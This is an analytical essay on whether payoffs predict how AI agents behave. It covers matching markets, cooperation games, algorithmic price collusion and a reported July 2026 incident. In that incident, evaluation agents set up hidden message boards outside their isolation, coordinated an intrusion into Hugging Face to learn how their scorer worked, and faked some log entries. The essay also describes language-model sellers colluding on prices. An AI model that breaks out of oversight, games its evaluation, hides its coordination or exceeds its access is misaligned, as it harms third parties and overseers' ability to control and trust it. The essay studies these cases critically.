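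Honest rankings made the match more predictable. A match is stable if no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86% of trials in every condition. When the agents instead negotiated by talking with randomly assigned partners, they never reached a stable match in more than 60% of trials. Letting applicants choose whom to talk to made stable matches more common, and in a few conditions nearly every match was stable.

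Agents also lied under the Boston rule, which makes each acceptance final immediately, so an applicant who lists a popular place first may lose both that place and its second choice. Those who lied often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, lying often made an agent worse off. A designer might therefore predict that some agents will try to exploit a rule, but should not assume they will find the best way to do it.

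The agents sometimes mentioned the rules' names and dominant strategies, although the prompts included neither. They may have recalled published results instead of working out the answer, in which case they might do worse under a newly invented rule. GPT was also less honest when the places were labeled as companies than when they were labeled as schools or nurseries, although the preferences and rules were identical.

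In the collective-risk game, contributing nothing is also the dominant strategy when the risk is zero, yet most models contributed. One likely reason for the difference is that an applicant's goal is already clear from its ranking of places. The original prompt for the collective-risk game did not specify a goal, and most models stopped contributing at zero risk once the researchers added one.

### Strategies written as code

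In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told each model to write a strategy for a whole game in words and then translate it into a program, rather than asking the model for every move. The program decides whether to cooperate from the number of players who cooperated in earlier rounds. A designer can read the program before using it, or run it on every possible history. With four players and seven rounds, there are 5,461 histories to check. The programs also take little enough compute to run in groups of up to 256.

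The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Half the prompts asked for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic", and half for a selfish one. Each model wrote 512 strategies of each kind for each of three games, 9,216 in total.

In the public goods game, the rules double each contribution of 1 and divide it equally among all the players. A contributor gets back 0.5 in a group of four but about 0.03 in a group of 64, so not contributing is dominant in any single round. Over all possible histories, Claude's selfish strategies cooperated 8% of the time, Gemini's 14% and GPT's 9%. Their collective strategies cooperated 68%, 39% and 67% of the time, respectively. Changing one word in the instructions therefore had a large effect on cooperation, even though the payoffs stayed the same.

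The outcome also depended on the model, so a designer could not have predicted it from the payoffs and the instruction alone. Groups made up entirely of GPT's selfish strategies did almost as badly as the game allows. Groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies still did well, because those strategies cooperated much more than the other models' in every round except the last.

The other two games were a version of the collective-risk game and a game with a shared resource that can run out, as in Harvest. In the resource game with a group of 64, Gemini's strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare even when all of them were collective. Claude's and GPT's strategies did well under the same conditions.

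### Users who copy successful agents

Payoffs can influence a population even if no agent considers them, because users may switch to agents that earn more. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude. Users compared results with randomly chosen others and tended to copy anyone who had earned more. The table shows the results after 2,000 rounds of copying, averaged over 100 simulations. Welfare runs from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best.

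| | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

In large groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games. The researchers suggest that cooperation survives in small groups because some of them happen to contain only collective strategies, and these groups do well enough that others copy them. In the public goods game, contributors also get a larger return in small groups, which probably helps. The exact shares depend on how strongly users respond to differences in earnings, and real users may have other reasons for staying with a model.

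Huynh and colleagues ran a similar simulation with payoffs recorded from their own models, but kept groups at six and varied the population size. When the population was a single group, copying favoured Qwen3, which tended to contribute less than its partners. At a risk of 90%, groups then reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the researchers chose a model at random. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, copying favoured Gemini, which contributed an equal share, at both moderate and high risk.

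Within one group, a player who contributes less always keeps more than its partners, even if this makes the group fail. In a larger population made up of many small groups, a player who makes its own group fail can earn less than players in groups that succeeded. This is compatible with the finding that large groups favour selfish strategies, because enlarging a group has a different effect from adding more small groups. To predict which agents will spread, a designer needs to know which agents play together and whose earnings users compare.

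### Teams that train on a reward

Rewards can also train teams of language models, where the results about learning and equilibrium selection are relevant again. In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) study two ways of doing this. One trains a small controller to choose settings, such as how random the answers are, while the models stay fixed. The other fine-tunes the models. They argue that such teams are often unstable because several conventions would work and nothing determines which one the agents follow. For instance, one agent may try to divide up a task while another expects a debate.

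One of its results concerns training that keeps returning to a worse equilibrium. Suppose two equilibria differ in total reward by $\Delta_W$, and from training round $k_0$ onwards the team plays the worse one with probability at least $p_0$ and otherwise the better one. The expected loss over $T$ rounds, compared with always playing the better one, is then

$$\text{Regret}(T) \geq p_0\, \Delta_W\, (T - k_0 + 1).$$

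In the stag hunt, two hunters get 8 in total from a stag and 6 from hares. If they both hunt hare in at least 30% of rounds, they lose an average of at least 0.6 per round, or at least 600 over 1,000 rounds. Regret here is the team's shortfall from a better equilibrium, whereas in the price-of-anarchy results it is one agent's shortfall from its own best fixed action. Two hunters who always hunt hare have no regret of the price-of-anarchy kind, because neither could have done better by switching alone. The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, and does not show that teams of language models keep choosing the worse equilibrium.

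The proposed remedy gives each agent a bonus for keeping some randomness in its choices. If the bonus is large enough relative to how strongly the agents affect one another, the game has a single quantal response equilibrium, and under some further conditions training converges to it quickly. This makes the outcome easier to predict but not necessarily better. In the stag hunt, whenever the bonus is large enough to leave a single equilibrium, each hunter chooses stag less than half the time.

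On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, the controller scored 4.3 percentage points higher on average than comparable methods, and fine-tuning scored 8.5 points higher. These gains suggest that the training is useful, but the scores only measure how often a team solves its task, so a designer could not use them to predict which convention a team would adopt.

### Whether more capable models follow payoffs more closely

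The two Qwen models in the environmental scenarios come from the same family, so they offer the most direct comparison of model size. With payoffs visible and no personas, the larger model reached an equilibrium more often than the smaller one in the tragedy scenarios, but much less often in the green ones. Over all 265 runs, the larger model reached an equilibrium in 33%, compared with 55% for the smaller one. Llama reached one in 72%, but only because most of the scenarios were green.

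Among the newer models in the collective-risk game, GPT-5.6 Luna came closest to the payoff-based prediction when given a goal, while Grok 4.20 barely responded to either the goal or the risk. These models differ in many ways besides capability, so the comparison is better evidence of differences between model families than of the effect of capability. Huynh and colleagues also point to evidence that models trained to reason at length can contribute less in public goods games. Such models would be easier to predict from their payoffs, but the group would do worse.

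The experiments leave the strongest current models largely untested. Researchers turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning in the matching study, used low reasoning effort to write the strategies and, for the collective-risk game, chose models suited to running many agents, including versions of Qwen3 and Grok that do not reason at length. A stronger model might act on its payoffs more consistently, but a designer could confirm this only by changing the payoffs and checking whether the behaviour changed too. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed almost exactly what was best for the group at a risk of 90%, and only the tests at lower risk showed that it would have contributed the same amount anyway.

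## Evidence from markets and from incident reports

Outsiders seldom know what reward a deployed agent was trained on. Pricing software is a partial exception, because a firm that uses it presumably wants profit, and economists have studied that objective with theory, simulations and field data. A second kind of evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems. Investigators later published what the evaluation had scored and much of what the agents wrote to one another.

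### What the profit motive predicts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two sellers of similar products set their prices at the same time, over and over. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later put language models into the same market. In their version, each unit costs 1 to make, and at prices $p_1$ and $p_2$ seller $i$ sells

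$$q_i = 100\,\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units per period. Its reward is its own profit, $(p_i - 1)q_i$.

| Prices | Profit per period |
|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 each |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.8 each |
| One charges 1.66, the other 1.92 | About 41 and 20 |

If the sellers met only once, the predicted price would be the equilibrium price, 1.47. Both would earn 50% more at 1.92, the price a monopolist owning both firms would charge, but either could then gain about 7 by cutting its own price to 1.66. This is a social dilemma for the sellers, though their customers benefit when the sellers fail to cooperate.

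Repeated play allows the higher price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.92 until one of them cuts, and 1.47 forever after. A seller that cuts earns 41 once and 22.3 in every later period, so it does better by not cutting when

$$\frac{33.8}{1-\delta} \geq 41 + \frac{22.3\,\delta}{1-\delta},$$

where $\delta$ is the discount on future profit. The condition holds when $\delta$ is above about 0.4. Charging 1.47 in every period is still an equilibrium, and the folk theorem adds many patterns in between. A regulator who expects competitive prices because every seller is selfish has therefore picked one equilibrium out of many.

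### Sellers that learn by trial and error

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning to find out which prices selfish learners reach. Each seller keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of what it will earn by charging price $a$ when the recent prices were $s$. After it charges $a$, earns $\pi$ and sees the new prices $s'$, it updates that estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big].$$

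The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Most of the time the seller charges the price with the highest estimate, and occasionally it tries one at random. The sellers start with no knowledge of the market and cannot communicate. But $s$ includes the rival's recent prices, so a seller can learn to respond differently after a price cut, which it would have to do to punish one.

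No theorem guarantees that two such learners will settle, so the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each set of parameters and examined the outcomes. Prices were typically somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the one-shot equilibrium. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers rose, but was still substantial with three or four. It also persisted when the sellers differed in cost and demand.

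High prices alone would have been weak evidence of a learned strategy. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. The firms held back output, which raises prices, and they held back even more when they had no memory and ignored the future. Firms without memory or concern for the future cannot punish a rival, so no equilibrium supports their holding back. They had probably failed to learn their best action, for instance because they explored too little. This kind of failure has become known as collusion by mistake.

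Calvano and colleagues reply that their sellers' strategies are optimal or close to it, and include punishments. A seller stuck at a high price through poor exploration would have no reason to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting its own price and then raising it again. They add that firms would soon drop software that optimised badly. Their reply is convincing for the sellers they simulated, but it doesn't make the outcome predictable from profit alone. Fish and colleagues cite work by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which Q-learning sellers behaved quite differently when given the information that demand falls as price rises. That information changed how the sellers learned, but not the profits they earned at any given prices.

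The simulated sellers also took hundreds of thousands of periods to finish learning. At one price change an hour, 300,000 periods would take 34 years. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm might train its software in a simulator first, but Calvano and colleagues treat the time scale as an open issue.

*Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) simulates Q-learning sellers who observe demand as it rises and falls. Undercutting is most profitable when demand is high, so theory predicts that moderately patient sellers will lower their prices in booms and keep them fairly high in downturns. In the simulation, the sellers still keep their profits above the competitive level. Compared with sellers who face fixed demand, they earn more when the discount factor $\delta$ is low and less when it is high. An analyst would need to know the discount factor as well as the profit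 formula to predict even whether changing demand raises or lowers profits.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, but economists had no record of when each station adopted it. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred adoption from prices. They looked for sudden, lasting changes in each station's pricing behaviour, using measures that the software should affect. Most of the changes occurred around the time the software spread, which supports the method in general but doesn't confirm that any particular station adopted the software.

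Comparing the margins of adopters and non-adopters directly would be misleading, because a station might adopt software in response to a change in its market. The researchers therefore relied on whether the brand's headquarters had adopted it. A head office decides for many stations at once, so its decision should have little to do with conditions at any one of them. An earlier working-paper version by Assad gives these estimates:

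| Stations | Change in margin after adoption |
|---|---|
| Stations with a local competitor | 9% increase |
| Stations without a local competitor | No increase |
| Two-station markets, one adopts | No change |
| Two-station markets, both adopt | 28% increase |

If the software raised margins only by judging demand better, it should also have raised them at stations without a competitor. It raised margins only where stations had rivals and, in two-station markets, only where both stations used it, which is the pattern tacit collusion would produce.

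A rule much simpler than a learned strategy might also have raised margins. If both stations' software matches any price cut within minutes, neither station has time to win customers by cutting, and a programmer could write that rule without any learning. The study cannot distinguish these explanations because the researchers saw prices but not programs. They inferred who used an algorithm and did not know each algorithm's objective. A head office might also have introduced other changes along with the software, although those changes would explain the result only if they raised margins just where stations compete. The study is good evidence that pricing software can soften competition in a real market, but it does not test a prediction made from a known reward.

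Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Adams, Fang, Liu and Wang, which finds that AI-related jobs have grown more than tenfold since 2010 as a share of all pricing jobs, and that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. This evidence leaves the same gap, because better forecasting could explain the faster markup growth as well as collusion could.

### Sellers run by language models

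A language model can set prices without years of trial and error in a market. Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers and ran each market for 300 periods. In every period, each model received up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales and profits, plus notes it had written earlier. The instructions made long-run profit the top priority and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was also a program. The models could affect each other only through prices.

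The researchers compared two endings to the opening instructions, with 21 runs for each and the same profit formula throughout. The first ending repeated that the model should not do anything to undermine profitability. The second encouraged riskier experiments and reminded the model that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices were above the one-shot equilibrium with both endings, but much higher with the first, where they sometimes exceeded the monopoly price. Models given the first ending consistently answered correctly when asked how a lower price affects sales, so the wording seems to have changed what the models emphasised rather than the information they had.

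The same sensitivity appeared in an auction where two bidders valued an item equally at $v$ and the winner paid its bid. In the one-shot equilibrium, both bid $v$ and earn nothing. Bidders earned an average of $0.115v$ when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and $0.006v$ when reminded that higher bids win more often. There were only 12 runs for each reminder, but the gap is large.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers read the models' plans, some of which contained warnings against starting a price war. They returned to early points in the recorded runs, replaced a model's plan with one of these warnings, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Its price rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted a plan to undercut the competitor instead, the price fell by 0.038. Erasing the notes cannot explain both results, so the plans influenced the prices,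 but the effects were small compared with the monopoly markup of 0.92.

Fish and colleagues also report that the models' pricing is consistent with rewards and punishments. With the first ending, a cut of 0.10 by the competitor was associated with a price about 0.01 lower in the next period, and the response then faded. This punishment is very mild. At this rate, a seller that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66 for one period would gain about 7 and lose only about 3 afterwards. The estimate averages over ordinary price movements, and a large cut might provoke a harsher response. Still, the objection about collusion by mistake is stronger here than for the Q-learning sellers, because the models may have kept prices high to avoid a price war that their competitor would not have started.

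Changing the stated objective had less effect than changing the emphasis. In another version, the instructions added that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, which should make future punishment matter less. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the addition. The small difference is not strong evidence against the theory, because the instructions didn't specify how much to discount later profit, and in this market any discount factor $\delta$ above about 0.4 is enough to support the monopoly price.

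In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, using only the first ending. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit 27.2. They describe these as about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, but the price is closer to 70% of the way and the profit to 40%. Two sellers that both charged 1.79 throughout would have earned about 32.5 each, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, periods or runs. This more capable model still priced above the competitive level, but the test doesn't show whether the wording matters as much as it did for GPT-4.

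Language models can also restrict competition in ways that a price comparison would miss. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models with lasting memory divided several product markets among themselves without communicating. It also reports a 2026 finding by Affonso that shopping platforms and sellers can separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. An analyst looking only for collusion between competing sellers would miss this exploitation.

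All these experiments use small, simple markets, and Fish and colleagues deliberately closed every channel except prices. They cite a 2026 experiment by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which other channels were open and the models used them to collude.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

Communication that nobody had planned for played a much larger part in the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published the fullest outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written by two of its staff members and one from Redwood Research.

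Each agent in the evaluation received a target program and had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, by using one specified weakness. An agent passed if it submitted the right flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages in shared infrastructure, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

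METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, not stealing solutions. It used an AI classifier to tag the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The classifier found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them, an interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89, and a wish to help other agents in 21. One agent could have several tags, and METR did not check them in detail, so the difference between 97 and 89 is weak evidence for its conclusion. Better evidence is that many agents were already confident that their task had no solution to steal.

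### What an analyst could have inferred from the scoring rule

Many of the agents were right that their tasks could not be solved as specified. According to METR, the benchmark's developers estimate that in roughly 30% to 40% of the tasks, the specified weakness cannot produce the flag, which the developers had not intended. If a pass is worth 1 and a failure 0, honest work on such a task earns 0, while a cheat that succeeds with probability $p$ earns $p$ on average. An analyst who knew about the impossible tasks could have predicted that agents trying to maximise their score would look for ways to cheat.

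The prediction still requires evidence that the agents would try to maximise their score. An evaluation does not train an agent on its score, so any tendency to pursue a high score must come from earlier training, as with the models that learned to rewrite their own tests. OpenAI withheld some details of how it trained the main model, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

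An analyst who worked from the scorer's actual code would have predicted a much less dramatic form of cheating, in which the agents submitted flags they had worked out without solving the tasks. The agents had such flags within hours, and these would have passed because OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The agents held back because they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. The instructions warned that approaches other than solving the tasks would fail, and the agents had read a paper about the benchmark that seemed to describe such a check.

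The agents therefore attacked in response to a scoring rule that they expected but that did not exist. An analyst would have made a better prediction by reading the instructions, as the agents did, and asking what would help someone who believed them. In a causal diagram, information about the scorer would have met the criterion for value of information, because it might have helped an agent pass. But the diagram would not have identified Hugging Face as the place to look for it. The agents turned to Hugging Face because it hosted records of similar exercises, which they hoped would contain clues.

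### What depended on the messages

OpenAI's plan treated each agent as working alone, so a diagram of the evaluation would have had no arrows between agents. Leaving out those arrows also hid the deadlock in two-rooms. Once the agents could exchange messages, one agent's discovery changed what was worth doing for all the others. When one agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face and another confirmed it, the share of agents on the message board that had joined the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. The agents also divided up the work, and a few assigned tasks to hundreds of others.

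The individual score explains least well why agents took risks for one another. Some ran experiments that could make their own task fail, only to give the others information about the scorer. Many of these agents believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen a flag obtained the wrong way. If an agent's score will be 0 whatever it does, every action is a best response, so the score gives it no reason to help or to refuse. One such agent reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent, which still expected to pass, removed its experiment shortly before submitting because it judged that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit.

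Those two cases fit agents that care about their own scores. But the agent that called the sacrifice rational still had a very large budget left for its own task, and it agreed only after other agents urged it to. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain this, but METR did not investigate it. The agents also did not all act the same way, despite their shared circumstances. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes a passage about an agent that recognised the activity as malicious and decided not to take part.

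By July, past behaviour predicted the agents' communication better than the scoring rule did. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, an article on the company's technical report, states that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In METR's account, agents were already using a message board on 26 June. OpenAI erased that board on 6 July and approved new evaluations the next day, and by the evening of 8 July agents had set up another. An analyst with these records could have predicted a new message board without knowing the scoring rule. OpenAI's technical report also claims that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, but they would have done so during the attack rather than predicting it beforehand.

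### One incident, explained afterwards

Everyone who has analysed the scoring rule since July already knew what the agents had done. An analyst who knows about the attack can easily trace a path to it from the impossible tasks, but will find it much harder to say how many other paths they would have listed beforehand. Nobody can tell from a single incident how often the same rule would lead to the same result.

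METR's data also lack a comparison group. METR reviewed about 1,300 records, nearly all selected because the agents had used the message board or shown signs of taking part in the intrusion. The records document what those agents did and wrote, but not how they differed from the tens of thousands of others that OpenAI launched alongside them. METR reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The tasks are a plausible cause, but the agents also had long running times and a message channel.

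The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, some of which ran to millions of tokens. They found that these assistants made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. About 7% of the records also contained entries that the agents had faked, although the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI also chose the dates, which Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives as 7 to 13 July. METR gives a formal start of 26 June but drew almost all its evidence from 7 July onwards.

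Researchers could separate the possible causes by rerunning the evaluation in a sealed environment, giving some groups only solvable tasks and others no way to exchange messages. METR could not do this with the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.
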